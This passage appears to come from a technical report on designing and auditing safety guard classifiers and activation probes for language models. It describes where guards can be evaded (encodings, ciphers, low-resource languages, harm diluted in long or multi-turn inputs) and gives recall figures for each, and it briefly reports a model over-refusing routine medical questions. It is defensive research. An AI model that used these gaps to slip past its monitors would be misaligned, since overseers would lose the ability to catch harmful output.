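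Most guards return only a verdict or a score, so operators cannot check a guard's understanding by asking it questions. But they can write matched pairs of requests that look as similar as possible, where only one request in each pair breaks the rules. A guard that understands the requests will flag far more of the harmful ones. If the two flag rates are about equal, the guard is missing the relevant meaning. For example, a guard that flags 12 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones across 200 pairs has given no real sign of understanding them.

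An audit might produce results like these, which are invented:

| Region | Questions the model answers correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English text | 95% | 94% | 1% | Screened |
| A language with little training data | 88% | 6% | 5% | Unscreened |
| Text beyond the guard's context window | 90% | 1% | 1% | Unscreened |
| An unusual text encoding | 70% | 97% | 96% | Blocked, harmful or not |
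| A notation that neither model knows | 3% | 2% | 2% | No gap yet |

If nearly all of this service's traffic were short English text, the guard's average recall would be close to 94%, but its recall against an attacker who knows about the context window would be only 1%. The guard cannot read the unusual encoding either, but it flags almost everything written in it. This is safe, and it is acceptable if few honest users need the encoding.

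The operator should test the guard in every language in which the protected model gives useful answers, including mixtures of languages. Testing only the languages that the guard's developer lists as supported is not enough, because the gap between the guard and the model consists of the languages missing from that list.

To test the effect of length, the operator can keep the same pairs and vary how much harmless text surrounds them and where in the document they appear. Some pairs should depend on two passages that are far apart, to test guards that work on excerpts.

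The media test covers images, audio and anything else the model accepts, and should include requests split between text and an image. The formats to test include code, tables, encoded text and different file types. If the protected model can run programs or open files, the operator should test it with those tools, since they may let it read material it could not read without them.

In specialist fields, the guard may recognize every word of a request and still miss its purpose. The pairs should therefore differ in a way only an expert would notice, and experts have to write them. This is likely to be the most expensive part of the audit, and it is the most important part for biological and chemical weapons.

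A guard may also have gaps that appear only when values are combined. For example, it may handle Swahili and handle long documents, but fail on long documents in Swahili. If each of the five categories had ten values, there would be 100,000 combinations, too many to test. Testing each value separately takes 50 tests, and testing every pair of values from different categories takes 1,000. An operator could start with the 50 and then concentrate on combinations that include values the guard handled poorly.

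The operator should treat every region that only the protected model understands as unscreened, and count the guard's recall there as zero. This includes regions where the model understands only some of the inputs, because a model that answers 40% of disguised questions correctly may be good enough for an attacker who can ask several times and compare the answers.

The operator can block an unscreened region, which may be reasonable for a rare encoding but would shut out millions of people if the region were a language. The operator can also escalate all inputs in the region to a guard that can read them, or send them to a less capable model. Translating or decoding the inputs before screening may also let the original guard read them. If none of these options is practical, the operator should allow the region only if the other safeguards would be sufficient with no guard at all.

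An audit finds gaps only in the regions somebody thought to include. To look for gaps elsewhere, the operator can sample requests that the guard let through, have the protected model restate each one in plain English, and run the guard on the restatements. If the guard passes a request but flags its restatement, the request may belong to a region missing from the audit.

The operator also has to repeat the audit whenever the protected model changes, even if the guard stays the same. In the table, the notation that neither model can read is harmless only because the protected model answers 3% of questions in it. If the next version answers 60%, inputs in that notation will go unscreened from the day of the upgrade.

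## Choosing how capable the guard must be

If an audit finds inputs that the protected model can interpret but the guard cannot, the operator can use a larger guard, or one that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Both options cost more per request, and neither seems to improve results much on standard benchmarks.

### How close small guards come

Labelling a request as harmful is a narrower task than answering it. A guard only has to recognize that someone is asking how to make a nerve agent and pick one of two labels, while a model answering the request would have to get every step right.

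Zaratiana and colleagues built GLiGuard, a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, by training DeBERTa, an encoder like the one in GLiNER Guard, on WildGuardTrain, a public collection of labelled prompts and answers. They compared it with six guards 23 to 90 times larger on nine benchmarks. On the five prompt benchmarks, GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7, which was only 1.7 points below the best guard, PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that shares its name with the multilingual benchmark. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 82.5, and ShieldGemma, with 27 billion, scored 69.6. On the four answer benchmarks, GLiGuard came second with 82.7, behind Qwen3Guard with 84.1.

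GLiGuard was also much faster. On one A100 graphics processor, it checked a 64-token text in 26 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. At 1,024 tokens, they took 73 and 486 milliseconds. Size explains only part of this gap. ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds on the short text despite its 27 billion parameters, because it outputs a single word while Qwen3Guard generates a longer verdict.

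*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, with GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Na trained LeanGuard on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples, with the reasoning removed. LeanGuard had an average F1 of 82.9 on 13 public test sets, compared with 82.1 for the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and 82.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version. It used about a hundredth of the computing time of the 1-billion-parameter version.

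Other teams have also found that small guards can perform about as well as larger ones. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on the same two datasets, and the larger one had no significant advantage. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter guard for screening answers that matched the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard on six English benchmarks.

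### Why similar scores can mislead

Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show any benefit from reasoning. There are several reasons to think they may also be too easy to show any benefit from a larger guard model.

Na's guards had similar F1 scores but caught very different shares of harmful cases at a low false positive rate. When Na set each guard to flag 1% of harmless cases, the small guard, LeanGuard, caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard still missed more than half, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it could not have caught more.

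Test data may also resemble training data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on one part of the WildGuard collection and tested it on another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and some new. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of the benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian, though smaller at 5 billion parameters, generalized much better, with a drop of only 6.5 points.

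Small differences in F1 may also come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed GLiGuard's errors and found that many of the labels in those cases were debatable, including one that marked a request for a hit man as safe. If even a few percent of labels are wrong, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

GLiGuard's genuine errors included flagging innocent sentences that contained alarming words and missing harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. On XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless requests that look harmful, it scored 74.3 when judging answers, while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 94.7. The averages mostly hide this 20-point gap.

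Large guards are vulnerable to attacks too. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, both with 8 billion parameters, on texts from three benchmarks and on versions of the same texts altered by 12 attack methods. Both guards scored 100% on the originals and between 0% and 35% on the altered texts. The perfect scores are partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only examples on which Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers agreed, but the drop under attack is still large. Adding a small trainable component, less than 0.1% of the guard's size, and training it on 600 examples raised Llama Guard 3's average accuracy under attack to between 87% and 94%, but lowered its accuracy on the original texts to 92%. Since the training examples came from the same three benchmarks and included similar attacks, the repaired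 guard might do much worse against a new kind of attack.

### What extra size buys

Comparing guards from one family shows the effect of size most clearly, because they usually share much of their training. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, tests two families on several kinds of prompt. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same families on reasoning traces, the steps that some models write out before they answer. The table gives F1 scores. The first three rows use Qwen3Guard's stricter setting.

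| Input | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 75.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Known attacks | 92.0 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Prompts in many languages | 79.3 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning traces | 71.8 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

A guard more than ten times as large gains at most about two points on ordinary prompts and known attacks, but three to six on multilingual prompts and four to eight on reasoning traces. The small YuFeng-XGuard learned from the large one, which probably helps it score nearly as well on familiar material.

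Familiarity may also explain why the two YuFeng-XGuard models tie on prompts but not on reasoning traces in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Alibaba's team used S-Eval, a collection of harmful prompts, as a foundation for its training data, and Wu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from the same collection. The reasoning traces were new text, and the larger model scored nearly eight points higher on them.

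The guard's setting can matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. With the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters, treating the label as unsafe raised F1 on known attacks from 78.6 to 93.7, but lowered F1 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, from 81.3 to 63.7. With "controversial" treated as safe, the smallest version had a higher F1 on attacks than the largest (82.2 versus 78.6). When guards of different sizes are compared at different false positive rates, the differences in their scores partly reflect their thresholds.

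Size matters more when judging the inputs takes knowledge that is rare in the training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can judge if an assistant's replies follow a set of written rules. The test is based on questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. With everything in English, general-purpose Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 96.2 and 98.5. With the rules in English but the conversations in one of ten African languages, they scored 77.3 and 87.6. Testing only in English would therefore have shown a gap of about two points instead of ten.

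More parameters do not always help, even there. When both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.3 and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 52.0. Training for the right languages can also make up for a smaller size. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, again with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 83.1 on answers in 17 languages, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 77.6.

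The smallest guards, however, may not work at all. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers eight Southeast Asian languages, warns against using models of 0.5 billion parameters for safety because they can fail to flag anything. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that guards with 4 billion parameters or fewer struggle with ambiguous meaning and hostile paraphrasing. It instead uses a 14-billion-parameter guard, compressed by storing its parameters less precisely. Compression kept over 98% of the guard's accuracy on benchmarks and cut delay by a factor of 3.7, so compressing a large guard is an alternative to training a small one.

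Larger guards also seem better at making fine distinctions between kinds of harm. *CHILLGuard* (2026) tests two sizes of a Chinese-language guard on narrow categories of harm. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 8.5 points higher than the one with 1.7 billion on one group of categories and 6.9 points higher on another.

Unsafe instructions are even harder to detect in professional work. *SafePro* (2026) tests guards on unsafe instructions given to AI agents that do professional jobs. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of them, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. The researchers attribute the misses to a lack of specialist knowledge. They also attribute gpt-oss-safeguard's higher rate to its reasoning and its ability to follow a written policy, but the two guards differ in too many ways to separate these effects from that of size.

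### Whether the guard should reason first

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The F1 scores were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.0 to 73.0.

Na suggests that the reasoning guard's verdict is usually determined before it starts writing its reasoning. When he regenerated the reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 2.5% of another guard's text verdicts changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a guard that did rely on its reasoning could also reach the same verdict each time. Na's measurements of the guard's activations are more convincing.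 A linear probe's confidence that an input was harmful was about the same near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

These results concern small guards on familiar kinds of harm. Reasoning helped far more when Alibaba's team gave models rules they had not seen in training. One test used rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, caught 32% of violations without reasoning and 86% with it, and nearly everything it flagged was a real violation in both cases. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, caught 72% without reasoning and 91% with it, so the smaller model with reasoning caught more violations than the larger one without it.

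The two sets of results are consistent if reasoning helps a model work out what it has not already learned. After enough training examples, a guard can recognize an ordinary threat at once, but it has to compare a request with each condition of an unfamiliar rule. Na expects reasoning to help with this kind of task, where a policy has several steps or rules that combine.

Training can replace some of that work. YuFeng-XGuard learned from examples in which the rules kept changing, and it caught 84% of the shop violations without writing any reasoning first. It can explain its verdict afterward, which gives a human reviewer something to check without delaying the decision. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard that learns from written reasoning but writes none when it screens a request.

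An operator can also use a guard that reasons only when it needs to. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learned to reason about roughly a third of the policies it checked and matched the F1 of reasoning about all of them. A guard that gives its verdict directly is the sensible default when the gate's rules are stable and training data is plentiful. Reasoning is worth testing when the rules change often or an expert would need several steps to apply them.

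### Harm in a long text

A guard can miss a request in a long text that it would catch if the request appeared alone. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages among neutral Wikipedia paragraphs and tested 15 guards, counting two settings of some guards separately. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero.

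Most of the loss in recall came from dilution, meaning the guards processed the harmful passage but gave it less weight as the harmless text around it grew. When Chen and colleagues filled the long text with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless paragraphs, recall fell only from 85% to 68%.

The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model, fell the least, from 84% to 69%. But it flagged about 20% of the harmless texts at every length, which is far too many for a gate. Reasoning alone did not prevent a large drop, since the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which also reasons, fell from 88% to 45%.

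Splitting the text into pieces is a cheaper fix than using a larger guard. Chen and colleagues found that screening the pieces separately, with settings chosen for the text's length, improved the average performance of six guards by 22%. But false alarms add up across pieces, as they do across repeated checks of a conversation. A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces could flag about 3% of harmless documents with 32 pieces, so the operator has to set the threshold for whole documents.

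Splitting also fails when the harm depends on how several passages fit together. If page 3 describes a pathogen and page 40 contains a question about how to change "it", neither page may look harmful alone. The guard has to process both pages together and identify why the combination is dangerous, so paying for a more capable guard makes sense here.

### Asking about the topic instead of the danger

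The first stage of a cascade can avoid much of this difficulty by screening for a topic, such as biology, instead of for danger. A guard that screens for biology should flag both vaccine research and weapons work, so it needs to recognize the subject but doesn't need to tell the two apart or know what an answer would let someone do.

The weaknesses that Zaratiana and colleagues found in GLiGuard matter less when a guard only has to recognize a topic. Reacting to surface vocabulary causes false alarms when a guard judges danger, but vocabulary is good evidence of a topic. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse risky biology requests, includes prompts that avoid alarming terms or do not identify the biological agent. The danger in these prompts is harder to see, but a detailed laboratory question is usually still recognizable as biology.

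A topic classifier is also easier to train and test because its examples can be ordinary biology questions, which are plentiful and safe to share, whereas experts must write and label examples of dangerous requests. An operator can use ordinary questions to measure how often the classifier recognizes biology, but still needs a smaller test on harmful requests to check that they are no harder to recognize.

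Suppose 3% of the example service's 10 million daily requests concern biology, and all 100 harmful requests are among them. A topic classifier that finds 99% of biology requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send about 394,000 requests, or 3.9% of traffic, to a second stage. If harmful requests are as easy to recognize as other biology requests, 99 of the 100 reach that stage. It can wrongly flag about 2.5% of the harmless requests it receives and still keep false refusals below 0.1% of all harmless traffic. Only the second stage needs a more expensive model that knows enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI similarly uses a topical classifier as a first stage.

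Blocking everything the classifier flags would mean refusing about 4,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows what overly broad refusals look like to users. The model refused questions from medical licensing exams and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease, though the researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused these refusals.

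Topic detection works best when the topic is a small share of traffic and covers nearly all of the harm. Screening for cybersecurity would save much less on a service for programmers, where a large share of ordinary requests might count as on-topic. Topic detection is also poorly suited to fraud and harassment, which can involve almost any subject. An attacker can also disguise the topic, so the operator still has to audit this stage for a capability gap.

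When several topics need specialized judgment, the first stage can choose which specialized guard to use. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a router that sends each input to a guard trained for one type of threat. If the router picks the wrong guard, a harmful request may go undetected.

### A procedure for choosing

The operator should first choose a false positive rate, then set every candidate guard's threshold to meet it on harmless requests from the service's own traffic. Some guards will fail at this step because they return only a verdict, or because nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1. Na attributes the reasoning guard's poor recall at a 1% false positive rate to its scores being clustered near 0 and 1.

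The operator should then divide harmful requests into types, which can come from the comprehension audit, and make a separate graph for each type. Each graph should plot the guards' recall against their running cost, the delay they add and, as Wang and colleagues recommend, the extra GPU memory they occupy. A type matters if the protected model can understand requests of that type and a useful answer would cause serious harm.

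Average scores are a poor basis for choosing a guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares a 0.6-billion-parameter guard with four others on ten public benchmarks. The 0.6-billion-parameter guard came first on three and last on two, and its weaknesses did not split simply by language. The invented example below shows how an average can mislead a buyer. All three guards in it flag 0.1% of harmless traffic.

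| Type of harmful request | Small guard, cost 1 | Medium guard, cost 20 | Large reasoning guard, cost 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt request in English | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Overt request in Swahili | 71% | 90% | 92% |
| Dual-use biology | 22% | 48% | 81% |
| Intent spread over a long document | 8% | 35% | 78% |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 91% | 94% | 96% |

The average is weighted by an assumed mix of harmful requests, in which 90% are overt and in English, 6% are in Swahili, 3% concern dual-use biology and 1% are spread over long documents. The large guard's average recall is only five points higher than the small one's, and it costs 200 times as much. But an attacker can choose to spread a request over a long document, and the small guard catches 8% of those requests while the large one catches 78%. If the operator requires at least 75% recall on every type, only the large guard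 qualifies.

The operator can run the large guard on only some requests. Simple checks can identify long documents and Swahili, and a topic classifier can identify biology. Suppose these checks cost almost nothing and send 5% of traffic to the large guard, while the small guard screens the rest. The average cost is then about 11, a little over half the cost of running the medium guard on every request. If the checks find 97% of each type, recall on long documents is at least 76%, just above the floor. The operator would still need to test the combined gate and reset both thresholds.

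## Letting the guard use the model's answer and activations

An operator can help a small guard catch requests it cannot interpret on its own, without switching to a larger guard, by giving it a decoded or translated version of the input, the protected model's answer, or the protected model's activations. If these are not enough, the operator can escalate difficult requests to a guard as capable as the protected model.

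### Converting the input to plain text

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot and added a decoding layer to Llama Guard 3. The layer first tries to decode the prompt from a standard text encoding. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and a translation service translates it into English if it is. Otherwise, the layer tries all 25 shifts of a letter-shifting cipher and looks for a result the detector recognizes as English.

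The researchers also fine-tuned a small add-on (about 4 million parameters) to the guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. With both changes, the share of harmful prompts the guard blocked rose from 2.6% to 98.7% for the text encoding, from 4.8% to 84.9% for the cipher, and from 32.7% to 76.3% for Zulu.

The table shows how much each change contributed across all ten kinds of jailbreak in the test, only three of which encoded or translated the request. The false alarm rates are approximations calculated from the researchers' combined scores.

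| Arrangement | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning helped much more than decoding, and decoding added less than two points once the guard was fine-tuned. One likely reason is that every fine-tuning example was a jailbreak labelled unsafe. The guard could learn to flag an encoded prompt for its format alone, and it would then also block harmless requests in that format. The test could not reveal this problem because all 2,000 harmless prompts were plain instructions.

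The harm to people who send code, rare languages or encrypted data is therefore unmeasured. Developers often paste encoded data into a prompt, such as an image embedded in a web page, and decoding it gives the guard meaningless characters to judge. If the detector mistakes a related language for Zulu, the guard gets a bad translation. Encrypted data stays unreadable without the key, but a protected model that can run programs might decrypt it with a key the user supplies.

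Conversion can also garble a harmful request that the guard would have caught in its original form. Screening both versions avoids this, but it requires running the guard twice and makes false alarms more likely.

The decoding layer added a median of 37.7 milliseconds to the guard's 333, nearly all of it spent on the cipher. Most prompts needed no translation, so a prompt that did probably took longer. Some operators also cannot send users' text to an outside translation service.

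A decoder handles only the formats on its list. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends filters that can interpret common encodings, structured data and text extracted from other media, but only as one layer among several.

### Refusing what the guard cannot interpret

An operator can avoid decoding altogether by refusing strange inputs. A common measure of strangeness is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

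perplexity = exp( −average of ln P(token | earlier tokens) )

Yang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with its threshold set to flag about 1% of safe prompts. It blocked only 28.7% of the jailbreak prompts, the worst result among the guards they compared.

A filter like this fails if harmful prompts look ordinary, like the disguised prompts in the impossibility theorem. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) found this failure in practice. They told a Claude model to reject encoded messages and gave it examples. It caught every harmful request in five encodings that left the text visibly scrambled. In two encodings that produced ordinary-looking text, it caught 45.8% and 80.7%.

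A perplexity filter can also block many harmless requests in languages or notations that were rare in its language model's training data, so it cannot replace a guard that interprets the text.

### Reading the answer with the request

A model's answer to a disguised request often reveals what the request means. This was one reason Cunningham and colleagues replaced their input guard with an exchange classifier. The classifier first judges the prompt alone. It then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, reading each batch together with the prompt and the answer so far. The software stores the guard's computations on earlier text, so each check mainly processes the new tokens. The team did not need a new training method, because their ordinary input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

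Reading the request also helps the guard interpret the answer. If an attacker asks for an answer in code words, a guard that checks only the answer finds harmless vocabulary, but an exchange classifier can also use the instructions that gave those words their meaning.

Answers can be easier to judge than requests. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* argues that a harmful answer usually contains explicit evidence of harm, so the guard can classify it in one pass without reasoning. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) finds that existing datasets disagree more about which prompts are unsafe than about which answers are. It says this is because some datasets label borderline prompts safe, on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly, while others label them unsafe as a precaution. A guard that sees the answer doesn't have to predict how the model will respond.

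The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of guards because it used a larger model to check answers. The operator also spends compute on the text the model writes before the guard flags an answer. If the model can use tools, it may take a harmful action before anything harmful appears in its text, so the guard also has to check each action before it runs.

### How much the user reads before a flag

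If the service displays an answer as the model writes it, the user may read something harmful before the guard flags it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call this the exposure window. Their guard, StreamGuard, tries to shorten it by predicting where an answer is heading:

risk = average harm score of the likely ways to complete the answer

To create StreamGuard's training examples, four language models wrote 16 continuations of each unfinished answer. Another guard scored every completed answer for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the unfinished text. A neutral opening therefore gets a low score even if the answer it came from later turned harmful, while an opening that nearly always leads to harm gets a high score before any harmful text appears.

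StreamGuard's largest version flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence. It flagged another 2.5% later and never flagged the remaining 4.9%, so a user could have read at least one complete harmful sentence in about 60 of the answers. Even an on-time flag could come near the end of the first harmful sentence. The guard also wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers in a test set chosen to share vocabulary with harmful ones.

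*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks answers sentence by sentence. On five benchmarks, it flagged harmful answers after the model had written an average of 4.7% to 26.7% of the text, which would be 47 to 267 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. This delay matters more for a threat, which has its effect in one sentence, than for a long laboratory protocol, whose opening may be mostly background.

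An operator can reduce the exposure by displaying text slightly late. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, holding back the latest 50 delays the display by half a second and keeps the user from seeing the last 50 tokens before a flag.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) found that two existing streaming guards tended to flag answers before the first harmful token, which human annotators had marked in each of 300 answers. The researchers suspect that these guards react to keywords. An early flag is useful if the guard has correctly predicted harm, but a guard that reacts to keywords will also cut off harmless answers. An operator can check for this by running the guard on complete harmless answers and counting each answer it flags at any point as a false positive.

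### Using the model's activations

To answer a disguised request, the protected model has to recover at least some of its meaning. A probe can look for that meaning in the model's activations, so it doesn't have to decode the text.

Youstra and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that they had fine-tuned to answer encoded requests. Their linear probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt. On three encodings absent from its training data, it caught at least 96.8% of harmful requests, while OpenAI's moderation service caught almost none. Trained only on plain text, the probe did poorly on new encodings, but adding one family of encodings to its training data greatly improved it.

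These results probably overstate how well the probe recognized harm. All the encoded requests in the test were harmful, so a probe that detected only encoding could have scored just as well. Testing it on harmless requests in the same encodings would show whether it recognizes harm or only encoding.

### Training a probe to follow an answer

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe to follow an exchange as it unfolds. At each token t, it multiplies the model's activations hₜ by learned weights w and adds a constant b to get a raw score. The function σ converts this score to a probability between 0 and 1:

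sₜ = w·hₜ + b

P(harmful) = σ(sₜ)

They then made two changes to reduce false alarms. The first was to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Without averaging, one odd token could flag a harmless exchange. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all 16 is −3.25, which gives about 4%. A harmful passage usually produces high scores over many tokens, so its average stays high. In use, the team replaced the 16-token average with a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number.

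The second change was to the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Each exchange has a single label y for harmful or harmless, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph, because its label is "harmful" half the time. The team instead weighted the tokens by their scores:

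loss = Σ aₜ × CE(y, σ(s̄ₜ)), where aₜ = exp(s̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(s̄/τ)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions have average scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, however, a confident prediction of harm at any point gets a large penalty. This matches how the guard is used, since one flag stops the answer.

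### Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get harmful information about weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, and the team set each guard's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

When the probe used activations from all of the model's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did better than the smaller of two external guards and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse with fewer layers. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

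Combining the probe with the Haiku guard worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external guards, even though that pair costs more to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku guard's than the two external guards' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe uses different evidence. The researchers chose each guard's weight using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

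A probe takes almost no compute to run. The paper's example is a 27-billion-parameter model, assumed to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe is therefore a natural first stage. In the same tests, the researchers ran the probe on every exchange, used the Haiku guard only when the probe's score was high, and then averaged the two scores. This cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku guard alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external guards did, but in a cascade a flag only triggers a second check.

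The attacks were recorded, so nobody was adapting them to the probe. The test also truncated exchanges at 20,000 tokens, far fewer than many models accept.

### Retraining only the last layer

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to reuse the protected model's computation. They trained guards on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They measured average recall across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the low rates more weight than an ordinary AUC would.

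A linear probe performed about as well as a separate guard that used 2% as much compute as the protected model. A copy of the model's final layer, retrained as a classifier, slightly outperformed a separate guard that used 25% as much. The margin was small enough that the researchers call the two similar in their detailed results, but they roughly estimated that the retrained layer added only about 4% to the model's compute. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement.

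Separate guards can run in parallel with the protected model. The retrained layer can delay the answer, because the model has to process a short extra instruction after the prompt. The study covered only prompts, and its red-teamers had attacked other guards and had no access to the ones it tested.

### Short training examples and long inputs

A probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash using short prompts about cyberattacks, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by code, in inputs often over 900,000 tokens long.

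| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learns which tokens to weight most (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Takes the peak of a short moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Takes the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Takes the best 10-token window, with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. The attention probe has a similar problem, because even small weights on that many tokens add up. Using only the highest token score avoids dilution, but in a very long input, any of hundreds of thousands of tokens could have a misleadingly high score. The researchers chose the design in the last row, which uses the highest weighted average from any window of 10 tokens. The short window limits dilution,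 and averaging within it reduces the effect of single odd tokens.

Training on long inputs also reduced the attention probe's miss rate, to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A better design achieved a similar result without that expense. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best performed about as well as the one they had designed by hand.

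The chosen probe handled long inputs, but it still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten to look less suspicious.

### Adding terms when the score is uncertain

A linear probe adds up evidence from individual activations, so it cannot represent a combination that signals harm only when both parts are present. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the probe with higher powers:

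score = b + w·h + Σ λ(u·h)² + … + Σ λ(u·h)⁵

Each sum covers 64 learned directions u, and λ is a learned weight. Training fits the linear part first, then adds one power at a time without changing the earlier terms, so the probe can stop after any term and still give a usable classification. It computes the next term only if the current probability is close to 50%.

On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the complete probe raised F1 on the WildGuard collection from 88.0 to 88.9. The gains on three other models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points. Stopping early often gave about the same F1 as computing every term and took only slightly more compute than a linear probe.

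That is a small improvement for very little extra computation, but two of the design choices suit a gate poorly. The probe averages activations over the whole prompt, which was the worst method for long inputs in Google's tests. It also uses extra computation on prompts that score near 50%, which is the wrong region for a gate against severe harm. Both would be easy to change. The tests covered only prompts.

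### When a probe detects the topic

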